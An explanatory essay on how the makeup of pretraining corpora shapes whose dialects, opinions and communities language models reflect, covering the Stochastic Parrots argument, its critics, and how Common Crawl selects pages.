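# Whose voices language models represent, and how pretraining data decides it

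## How a language model learns from text, and what it means to be represented

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chat assistants run on language models. Developers train a model on a very large collection of text, most of it from the public web, instead of writing out rules of grammar or lists of facts for it to follow. The model learns grammar, facts, turns of phrase and opinions from the patterns in that text, so it matters whose text it is. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that size alone does not make such a collection neutral or diverse, and researchers have tested and disputed parts of that argument since.

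### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

Before training starts, a program called a tokeniser cuts the collection of text, or corpus, into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe the common method, in which the tokeniser starts from single characters, joins the two units that most often appear side by side into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

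Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which Serrano and colleagues compare to knobs on a machine. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A training program sets them automatically. It compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and moves on to the next stretch of text.

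Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. It produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using chosen examples of good answers, human judgments about which of two answers is better, or automatic rewards.

### Why the model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus

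Pretraining aims at a single number, the loss, and tries to make it as small as possible. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The penalty is steep for anything the model treated as nearly impossible, so ignoring a minority usage is expensive.

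Suppose that 90% of the writers in a corpus say "elevator" and 10% say "lift" for the same machine, and that the preceding words give no hint which is coming. If the model gives "elevator" the probability q and "lift" the rest, its average loss at this point is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.47 at q = 0.99, where the occasional "lift" adds a large penalty. It reaches its minimum, about 0.33, when 0.9/q equals 0.1/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.9, so the best prediction matches the frequencies in the corpus exactly.

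The same holds for whole vocabularies. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that the expected loss equals the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the data (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Lowering the loss therefore reduces that distance.

A language model learns to match how often words appear in its corpus rather than in the world. If people who say "lift" are a third of the English speakers a developer hopes to serve but a tenth of the corpus, the model learns the one-tenth share. These frequencies also depend on context. After a sentence about a block of flats in Leeds, most writers would put "lift", and a well-trained model learns that too. A form's overall share of the corpus sets the model's default, which matters most when the preceding text gives no cue.

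### How output can narrow further

To turn probabilities into text, some rule has to pick one token at each step. The usual rule has a setting called temperature, or t. According to *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), the rule raises each probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.82, gives 98.8% and 1.2%.

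| How the next word is picked | "elevator" | "lift" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Temperature 1 (the learned probabilities) | 90% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Always the likeliest word (temperature 0) | 100% | 0% |

A form that one writer in ten uses can thus appear once in 82 times, or never, even though the model learned its frequency perfectly. Developers have a good reason to accept this. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) points out that sampling from the full learned distribution can produce degenerate text, because it occasionally selects a very improbable token. A common remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. If that total is 0.9, "elevator" reaches it alone, and "lift" is excluded along with the nonsensical tokens.

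Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured such narrowing in real models. They needed models with public training text, which are few. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, separates proprietary models from open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, and warns that open weights do not mean open data. For OLMo, which has both open weights and open data, Wu and Farnia took openings of three to five tokens and compared the continuations in the corpus with the model's own. Their measure, which can be read as an effective number of distinguishable continuations, was 339 in the training data, 297 with plain sampling, 287 with nucleus sampling and 219 when the model always took the most likely token. Two other model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, showed the same order. The drop under plain sampling is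 surprising, because a model that fit the corpus perfectly would show none. But the snippets were only a few tokens long, and the measure does not show whose phrasing disappeared.

The narrowing could also compound across models. If a later corpus consisted entirely of text sampled at temperature 0.5, and developers sampled the next model in the same way, "lift" would fall from 1.2% to about 0.015%. This is an extreme case, because real corpora still contain a great deal of human writing. In a theoretical analysis of recommendation systems, *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) similarly finds that when platforms repeatedly retrain on data shaped by their own models, output can concentrate and rare items can vanish first.

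Reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of post-training, raises the probability of whatever earns a high reward, regardless of how often it occurred in the corpus. Xie and colleagues argue that even a slight advantage, repeated over many updates, pushes a favoured token's probability towards 1. Their experiments concern a model's confidence in its answers to quizzes and classification tasks, so applying this to dialects or opinions is an inference.

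American and British English are a real case of the elevator example. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora. Where the two varieties use different words, the American word accounted for 61% (in Wikipedia) to 75% (in a corpus of books) of uses. Where they differ in spelling, the American share was even higher. All ten models in their prediction test had a higher loss on the British version of otherwise identical sentences, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. In all five model families, the gap was larger after post-training than before, though no controlled experiment isolates the cause.

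Nayeem and Rafiei then classified answers from ten models released in 2024 and 2025. When the prompt asked for English without naming a variety, the classifier labeled between 66% and 79% of the answers American. American English was clearly the default, though less dominant than sampling at low temperatures might make it. The same classifier labeled 72% to 80% of the text in the six corpora American, so by this measure the answers lean American about as much as the corpora do. The comparison is rough, since most of the ten models come from developers who do not publish their training corpora. Asking for British English cut the American share of GPT-4o's answers to informal questions from 77% to 35%, so the request had a large effect but did not reliably produce British English.

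Low temperatures can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses, as well as its range of words. In the survey experiments of *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), low temperatures made the models' answers to several questions collapse onto a single option. Higher temperatures mostly fixed this, but Phi-3 still gave less varied answers than people do when it was instructed to answer as people of given backgrounds.

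### Coverage, portrayal and influence

People who complain that a group "is not represented" in a language model may mean any of three things. Coverage is how much text in the corpus was written by the group or in its language. Portrayal is how the corpus or the model's output describes the group. Influence is how much the group's language use and opinions shape the model's output.

The amount of data about a group and the way that data portrays the group can easily go wrong separately. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, gives examples of both problems. Well-known collections of face photographs contained too few people with darker skin, while text collections linked words for race, gender and disability with stereotypes. More photographs of people with darker skin would help with the first problem, but more text of the same kind would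 not reduce the stereotypes.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a corpus that gives languages coverage but gives their speakers hardly any influence. It holds about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, and is the largest open pretraining corpus for many of Europe's smaller languages. All of it is machine-translated from one set of 155 million English documents. A model trained on it can learn the grammar and vocabulary of such a language, but the choice of subjects, the opinions and the assumptions about what a reader already knows still come from whoever wrote the English pages. Any description of the language's speakers comes from those pages too, so the speakers have no say in how the corpus portrays them.

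The opposite cases are just as common. A community that publishes little online may appear constantly in the reports of journalists and travellers, so it has portrayal without coverage. And some people have far more influence than the amount of text they have written would suggest. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, contrast the people whose web pages fill the corpora, often without their knowledge, with the annotators who rank a model's answers in post-training and so affect what it treats as a good answer. Even then, a manager or client has often chosen the values that the annotators apply.

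Anyone who promises a "representative" corpus has to specify what they mean, because the word has several senses. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish a sample that covers the whole range of cases from one that mirrors the proportions of a population. For a small group, the two can conflict. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) observes that a model may work worse for smaller groups even when the data contain them in exact proportion, and that some researchers therefore call a dataset representative only if it holds equal amounts of data for each group. The elevator example gives another reason for their concern, since a corpus with a proportionate 10% of "lift" can still yield a model that almost never uses the word.

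### The steps of building a corpus

The route from the web to a finished, documented model has nine steps.

1. A crawler follows links and saves web pages, or the builder takes pages from an existing archive such as the non-profit Common Crawl.
2. A language classifier sorts the pages by language.
3. Filters, which are rules or classifiers, throw out pages that the builder considers junk, harmful or badly written.
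4. Deduplication software removes copies and near-copies.
5. The builder sets weights, which determine how often each part of the corpus appears in training.
6. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens.
7. The developer trains the model, first on the corpus and then in post-training.
8. Testers examine the model with text and questions that were not in its training data.
9. The builder documents where the text came from and what each step did to it.

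Some builders depart from the order in the list and remove duplicates before they filter. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) treats filtering and weighting as versions of one operation, which assigns each document a number of copies. A filter allows only zero or one, while weighting allows any whole number. Both change the word frequencies, and so change the target that the loss sets. If a filter drops half the pages that use "lift", the word's share falls from 10% to about 5%. If the builder instead keeps all of those pages and includes each one twice, the share rises to 18%.

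Training corpora have grown enormously. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens, which supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix. HPLT 3.0, a current open corpus from a European academic consortium, began as 7.2 petabytes of web archives and now holds about 30 trillion tokens in some 50 terabytes of compressed files (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, *HPLT 3.0*, 2026). That is around 75 times as many tokens as GPT-3's filtered crawl, though the comparison is approximate because the tokenisers differ.

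HPLT 3.0 covers almost 200 languages, and close to half of its tokens are not English. But English has 16 trillion tokens and Basque has 3.2 billion, a ratio of 5,000 to one. In as many as 25 of the language collections, most of them small and many of them African, more than half the documents come from websites of biblical text. A model trained on these pages will learn little from them about how people talk at home, argue about politics or complain about everyday problems.

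## The 2021 argument against ever larger language models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big. Models had grown quickly in the years before. BERT, an early Google model, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which appeared in early 2021, had about 4,600 times as many parameters (1.57 trillion) and was trained on about 47 times as much text (745 gigabytes). Bender and colleagues expected developers to keep building bigger models for as long as they scored better on tests.

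Bender and colleagues argue that even a collection on this scale leaves out some people's views of the world, and that these omissions are systematic.

### Where voices drop out

Text passes through four stages on its way from a writer to a training corpus. Bender and colleagues argue that at each stage, people at the margins of society lose more of their text than others do. The remaining text leans towards the hegemonic viewpoint, their term for the outlook of socially dominant groups, which people tend to treat as normal.

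The first stage is getting online. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in rich countries write a disproportionately large share of the web.

People also need somewhere they are willing to write. Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia are open to anyone in principle, but in surveys, most of Reddit's American users and Wikipedia's editors are men. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of Twitter that documented several cases in which people who had received death threats lost their accounts while the people who sent the threats kept theirs. Users treated this way post less or leave, and those who stay shape the platform to suit themselves, which makes it even less welcoming.

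Some of the people who leave write elsewhere, but crawlers follow links and may never reach their writing. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people in the United States and Britain whose blogs discuss in depth what ageism is and how it affects people. A crawler is less likely to find these blogs than ones with more links in and out.

The last step is filtering. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favoured pages that resembled ones Reddit users had linked to. The builders of another corpus, C4, removed every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms, some of them common on LGBTQ sites. Bender and colleagues point out that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed along with the gibberish.

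Four mild preferences can add up to a strong one. Suppose that a group makes up a share p of the population, and that at each stage its text survives at some fraction of the rate for everyone else's. If R is the product of the four fractions, the group's share of the corpus is

pR / (pR + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and each fraction is 0.8, R is 0.41 and the share falls from 10% to about 4.4%. No single stage looks unjust, and a builder who inspected only the filter would find a modest difference.

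The evidence for the four stages is uneven. Surveys support the first, and surveys and ethnography the second. The third rests on one community of bloggers, without a count of how many of their pages a crawl missed. The fourth is partly an argument from silence. Bender and colleagues' boldest conclusion goes further than any of this evidence. They write that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up more of the English training data than their prevalence in the general population would warrant. Showing that would require measuring opinions in the corpus and in the population on the same scale, and knowing that most of the writers are young men is not enough. They do cite a count of 63,000 documents from banned sections of Reddit in GPT-2's training data, which shows that such material was there but not that it was overrepresented. The C4 word list partly counts against the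 conclusion, since it also includes some racial slurs and white supremacist terms.

Language models can also portray groups negatively, even when the training data covers them. Bender and colleagues cite a study which found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were overrepresented in texts about mental illness. Audits can catch some of these biases, but auditors have to know in advance which groups to check. Most audits at the time started from the categories in American discrimination law, which leave out social divisions that matter in other countries.

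### Value-lock, documentation debt and who pays

A corpus also records the past. Social movements change how people talk, often on purpose, but a model trained before the change keeps using the older language. Bender and colleagues use "value-lock" for the danger that technology built on language models will entrench older, less inclusive views. Their main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or updated articles about earlier cases. A model trained on the older encyclopedia would have lacked both the new events and the new connections between old ones. Movements that the press ignores may leave very little text for a model to learn from, even in a recent corpus.

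"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation where a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The paper argues that without a record of what is in the data, nobody can trace a fault in the model back to its source, and people harmed by the model cannot hold anyone to account.

The third complaint concerns money and energy. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that, for English-to-German translation, one automated method of searching for better model designs cost an extra $150,000 in computing for each 0.1-point gain in BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. Such costs keep poorer institutions out of the research. The environmental harm extends beyond researchers, because climate change hits marginalised communities first. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which may be largely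 under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Bender and colleagues want teams to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before starting, and to choose what goes into a corpus instead of taking everything and then removing the worst. They advise builders to seek out communities that the web underrepresents, and suggest that builders could learn from historians who turned to oral testimony because colonial views dominated the written record. Their most specific rule is to set a budget for documentation first and then collect only as much text as that budget can document. They also recommend the pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes.

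"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raises one objection to its own argument: larger models had improved speech recognition, and so the automatic captions that many deaf people use, and moving away from scale might lose those gains. The paper replies that the largest models were usually too slow for live captions anyway, and that there may be other ways to improve speech recognition. If large models did turn out to be essential, developers could keep them for that purpose and look for ways to limit the harm from generated text, such as watermarks.

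### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous before its publication because it had set off a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Megan Kacholia, an executive, ordered Gebru in late November 2020 to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that he had been told not to send. By her recollection and notes, the list included no specific edits, only objections that the paper's treatment was casual and its picture too bleak.

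On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once her team was stable. In a second email, to an internal list for women, she accused the company of silencing marginalised voices and urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, which she said nobody acted on. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

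Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research division, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and had submitted the paper without waiting for comments. He also objected that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. But Gebru wrote in her own email that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. Employees replied to Dean in an open letter that Google had approved the paper internally and that 41% of such approvals came after the deadline, Vice reported.

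More than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest petition by 15 December, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, citing violations of its code of conduct and security policies. It closed its internal inquiry the same day, and Dean announced a plan to clarify how the company approves papers, as NDTV reported. The published paper lists four authors, one as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Slides for a later talk, Bender's *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit Mitchell by her real name, along with three contributors not named in the byline.

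Dean's two scientific objections deserve an answer apart from the employment dispute. On the first, Bender told MIT Technology Review, for *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), that she was open to adding to the draft's 128 references. The article also notes that the draft already mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper. The published version has more on efficiency. Dean had a point about the numbers, though. In April 2021 he and others, led by Patterson and Gonzalez, published a recalculation, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), and Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* puts the highest estimate Bender and colleagues had cited at 88 times too high. A smaller total weakens the case for making environmental impact the first consideration, though it does not change who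 bears that impact.

The second objection is stronger against the published text. Bender and colleagues mention word filters and further training on selected examples, but mostly to explain their limits, and they say little about how well such methods work. Post-training has since become the usual way to change a model's default output, so someone who read only the 2021 paper would miss the main tool developers now use.

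### Does size cause the skew?

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who endorsed most of the paper's content, thought it was wrong to focus on model size. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argues that every danger on the paper's list applies to small models too. A small model trained on bad text will repeat what is in it. He adds that the number of parameters does not determine energy use, since Switch-C uses only some of its parameters at a time and some smaller models are inefficient. Gebru replied on social media that "size" in the paper includes the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that even on this reading, the paper shows that size does not guarantee diversity or quality, but gives no reason to think that a large amount of good text would be worse than a small amount.

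Goldberg is right as far as the four stages go. The formula for a group's share of the corpus doesn't include the total amount of text. If a builder collects ten times as many pages and the survival rates stay the same, the group's share stays at 4.4%. Bender and colleagues make the same modest claim in their heading for this part of the paper, "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity".

More text of the same mixture can still help a model learn rare words. A word that appeared 50 times in the smaller corpus appears 500 times in the larger one, which may be enough for the model to learn what it means and who uses it. The model can then produce the word when the context calls for it, even though its default stays the same. In the "lift" and "elevator" example, scale helps a model learn that people in Leeds say "lift", but it doesn't make "lift" any more likely in a sentence with no sign of where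 the speaker is from.

Small corpora can also leave out minorities. Roman Werpachowski, in a comment under Goldberg's post, gives the example of the German Credit Dataset, a set of 1,000 entries that researchers often use to study fairness. Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would contain fewer than one on average. Careful documentation would not make up for that. Werpachowski adds that researchers who select data by hand can replace the accidental biases of the web with their own prejudices, as has often happened in the social sciences.

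Size could still cause skew indirectly, if it changed the survival rates. A builder with a thousand documents can read them all, while a builder with a billion has to rely on classifiers and word lists, which make cruder mistakes. Growth can also change the mixture. Adding web pages to a corpus of books and encyclopedia articles might bring in dialects and trades that publishers ignore, or it might bury a carefully chosen minority collection under advertising. The effect depends on which pages the builder adds, so builders have to measure it for each corpus.

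A dataset's size matters most directly for documentation. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need roughly 10,000 years to read the 400 billion tokens of GPT-3's filtered web text. The 3.2 billion tokens of Basque in HPLT 3.0 would take about 80 years, which a large team could divide among its members, but the dataset's 16 trillion tokens of English would take 400,000 years.

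A builder can document a corpus by reading a random sample, whose precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. Whether the corpus has a million pages or a trillion, about 10,000 randomly chosen pages are enough to estimate what share of it is, say, advertising, to within one percentage point, nineteen times out of twenty. On broad questions, then, documentation debt is less of a problem than Bender and colleagues suggest. Rare material is harder to document. If a community wrote one page in a million, a sample of 10,000 would miss it 99 times in 100, and the builder would not know how the corpus portrays it or whether a filter had removed half of its pages. Searching for the community's name would find more, but only a builder who already knew about the community would think to search. Documentation debt is therefore worst for small groups, which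 were the paper's concern.

In another reply under Goldberg's post, a commenter who signs as Mark gives a different defense of the focus on size. Mark argues that even a simple type of model becomes hard to interpret when it has a billion parameters, and that large models need expensive hardware, which keeps many outsiders from examining them. This is a fair point about scrutiny, but it doesn't connect size to the skew in the text.

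### Should a model reflect its data?

Goldberg's other criticism is political. He reads Bender and colleagues as wanting models to reflect the world as they think it should be, and argues that it is at least as legitimate to build a model that reflects its data faithfully. A model that had never seen a slur could not recognise one, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Historians and sociologists may want a model that keeps all the biases of a period. Where those biases would do harm, Goldberg prefers to deal with them in the application built on the model.

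Several readers replied that the paper doesn't prescribe this, and Goldberg added a note accepting that one could read the passage as a warning to users. The two sides are closer on slurs than they seem, because Bender and colleagues object that crude filters remove text in which people reclaim slurs and describe themselves positively.

A reader posting as MadamePratolungo objected that text scraped from the web does not represent the world. GPT-3, for example, associated Muslims with violence, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent. Few people other than students of online prejudice would want a model to repeat that association. Goldberg replied that by "data" he meant only the dataset itself, so a model of Reddit should reflect how people write on Reddit.

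That answer is sufficient for a historian's model. It does not help the developer of a general assistant, whose users have not asked for a model of Reddit. The developer has to choose some mixture of sources, and no mixture is simply "the data as they are". Goldberg also concedes that language models tend to overrepresent what is common in their training text and underrepresent what is rare, and Wu and Farnia later measured this narrowing. A developer who leaves the corpus unchanged therefore tends to get a model that is more lopsided than the corpus.

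### Whether newer methods have ended value-lock

Bender and colleagues assumed that even large companies could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. That assumption now looks weak, because developers release new models several times a year and many assistants can search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input before it answers, a method known as retrieval.

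Retrieval works well when a model is only missing information. An assistant that finds last week's article can use a name or term that did not exist when its training ended. But search engines, like crawlers, favour pages with many links, so the older bloggers who were hard for a crawler to find may be no easier to find in a search. Retrieval also mostly affects answers for which the assistant runs a search. When someone asks for a short story or a polite letter, the assistant usually relies on what the model learned in training.

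Even with frequent retraining, those defaults change slowly, because developers tend to add new text to the old. Suppose that nine years of pages use one term for a group of people, and that every page from then on uses another. If each year contributes the same amount of text, the new term accounts for 10% of uses after one year and half after nine, whether developers retrain annually or weekly. They can speed this up by giving recent pages more weight, and the date or topic of a prompt may lead the model to use the new term anyway. The change will take longer if some of the recent pages were generated by older models.

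Post-training is quicker. A developer who wants a model to adopt a new term can collect examples and change the default in weeks. This largely removes the technical obstacle, but it lets the company and its annotators decide, and they may follow a movement's usage, resist it or never hear of it. Bender and colleagues foresaw this difficulty when they wrote that further training would need careful curation to find text that captures the new framing. Newer methods have mostly solved the cost problem behind value-lock, but not the problem of whose changes get noticed.

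The term is also biased, because it rests on the assumption that newer language is more inclusive. Usage can also become less inclusive, in which case an older corpus would preserve the more inclusive vocabulary. A fair test would cover changes in both directions and compare models' default wording with current usage, with web search on and off.

### The claim about understanding

The phrase in the title comes from Bender and colleagues' separate argument that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning. They describe such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". That description fits current systems poorly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding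 AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Whether this amounts to understanding depends on how understanding is defined. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the parrot claim is false on some readings and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the claim clearly. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still classes large language models as machines for generating synthetic media.

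The argument about data doesn't depend on the claim that language models are parrots. A brilliant historian who had read only the victors' chronicles would still know little about the defeated, and might not know what was missing. A capable model can do more to compensate, for instance by noticing that its sources disagree or by allowing for their slant when a user asks. But pretraining rewards every model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, and reasoning can't recover the contents of texts missing from the corpus.

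### Five claims to test

Evidence can support or refute each of the following claims separately, and a builder might accept some and reject others.

1. **Sources are skewed.** The people whose writing reaches web archives differ in country, age, sex, language and opinion from the people whom the models are supposed to serve. If the two populations turned out to match, the rest of the argument would lose most of its force.
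2. **Filters add to the skew.** Filters remove a larger share of some groups' pages than of others', even among pages of similar quality. Equal removal rates would count against this.
3. **More data does not remove it.** As a corpus grows, the gaps between groups persist, both in their share of the text and in how well the model serves them. The two may come apart, since a model can improve for a group whose share stays flat.
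4. **Documentation cannot keep up.** Builders of very large corpora do not know, and cannot find out at reasonable cost, what their data contain. A corpus of trillions of tokens whose records let outsiders find and correct faults would be a counterexample.
5. **Costs fall on others.** The people who bear the environmental costs of training and running large models are not the people who benefit most. Testing this takes figures on where the power plants and data centres stand and who uses the models, as well as a total for emissions.

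## Choosing sources and crawling the web

Most builders of open corpora start from Common Crawl instead of crawling the web themselves. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded it in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only the big search engines had. According to Common Crawl, the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models in 2024 and found that 64% used at least one filtered version of the archive. Later filtering cannot restore pages that Common Crawl never fetched, so its choice of pages limits whose text these models can learn from.

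### How Common Crawl picks pages

Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. The crawler works from a database of known addresses, which held 25 billion of them in August 2023. A crawl stops at about three billion pages (Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl held 2.10 billion), so the addresses need a ranking. Since 2017 Common Crawl has relied mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from other domains. For a domain x, the score is

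H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links to x directly adds 1, a domain two links away adds a half, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing.

Suppose 20 blogs by older people all link to one another and no other site links to them. Each blog scores 19. A news site with 100 domains linking to it directly and another 1,000 two links away scores 100 + 1,000/2 = 600. If the news site then links to one of the blogs, that blog gains 1 + 100/2 + 1,000/3, or about 384. That one link adds about 20 times as much to the blog's score as the links from all the other blogs combined. Bender and colleagues suspected that crawlers would miss such blogs, and the formula supports their suspicion if the blogs really are cut off from the rest of the web.

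The score affects both whether the crawler visits a domain and how many of its pages it takes. Common Crawl has no fixed minimum score, and it raises the priority of new addresses and those it hasn't fetched for a while. Even so, about half the addresses in each crawl have appeared before. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. That is probably true, but good sites that few others link to can also rank low. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains also tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler tries not to overload servers. For example, the archive contains only some of Wikipedia's articles.

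Many crawled pages contain little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion page captures from January 2019 to August 2026, of which 58% yielded at least 500 characters of clean text.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, modelled the effect of this selection over time. The three work at Common Crawl. They measured how much the crawls of 2020 to 2025 overlapped and how quickly the total number of distinct domains grew. If every domain had the same chance of a visit, one set of numbers would explain both measurements, and it did not. A model with two groups fitted better: a core of well-linked domains that appears in every crawl, and a remainder that the crawler only samples. If κ is the core's share of all domains, and c is the chance that a crawl includes any given domain from the remainder, the core's share of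 a crawl is

κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c)

With made-up values of 10% for κ and 20% for c, the core takes up 36% of each crawl.

A builder can undo much of this by combining crawls. If no sites closed, ten crawls would reach 89% of the remainder at least once. Keeping one copy of everything would bring the core back down to 11%, but removing duplicates only within each crawl leaves it at 36%. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) explain in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that FineWeb, a widely used English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, removes duplicates only within each crawl because its developers found that models trained on the resulting data performed better. Among the English news articles that Li and colleagues extracted from FineWeb, 79 million entries came from only 21 million addresses.

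### Languages, countries and writers

About half of Common Crawl is English. Common Crawl (2024) says its data have always been biased towards English, and Baack says this is partly for a technical reason, which is that its servers are in the United States and multilingual sites tend to send them the English version. But the bias looks small compared with the web as a whole. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 50.5% of the million most visited sites were mainly in English, followed by Japanese at 6.2% and Spanish at 6.0%. Their sample of a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl had a similar mix of languages, apart from some extra German.

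Only about a fifth of the world's people speak English, but its share of a crawl that mirrored the web perfectly would be about two and a half times that. Common Crawl does not aim to correct for this. In *Q2 2026 Update*, its executive director, Skrenta (2026), describes the goal as a dataset "representative of the open web".

The differences between countries are much larger. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in each page's web address to label the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, by country. Coverage differed more than 100-fold between world regions. The data included 1.33 billion English documents from Britain and 546 Chichewa documents from Malawi.

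Small collections also tend to come from very few sites. Al Ghussin and colleagues studied 5,954 pairings of a language with a country, and in 34% of them a single domain supplied more than half the documents. In 83 pairings one domain supplied everything, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm. These figures are rough because web addresses suggested a country for only 26% of documents and do not show where the writer lives. The pairings also average about 20 countries for each of 297 languages, so many probably do not correspond to any community of speakers.

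Pages rarely state their author's age or sex, so evidence about both comes from surveys of particular sites. Bender and colleagues cited a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, and surveys of Wikipedia's editors in which only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. The Reddit figures, now ten years old, describe the users whose links OpenAI followed to build GPT-2's corpus better than they describe Reddit in 2026. Those users mostly linked to pages other people had written, so the male majority influenced which sites were included, regardless of who wrote them.

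The Reddit and Wikipedia figures are not enough to estimate how much of a whole crawl men wrote. The Wikipedia figures do concern authorship, but only on one site. Shopping is the largest category among the million most visited sites, at 18.6%, and a product description reflects the seller's interests more than its writer's sex.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can also keep their text out with a file called robots.txt, which sits at the root of a site and lists the pages that particular crawlers should not visit. For example, the two lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" close the entire site to OpenAI's training crawler. An asterisk in place of "GPTBot" applies the rule to every crawler.

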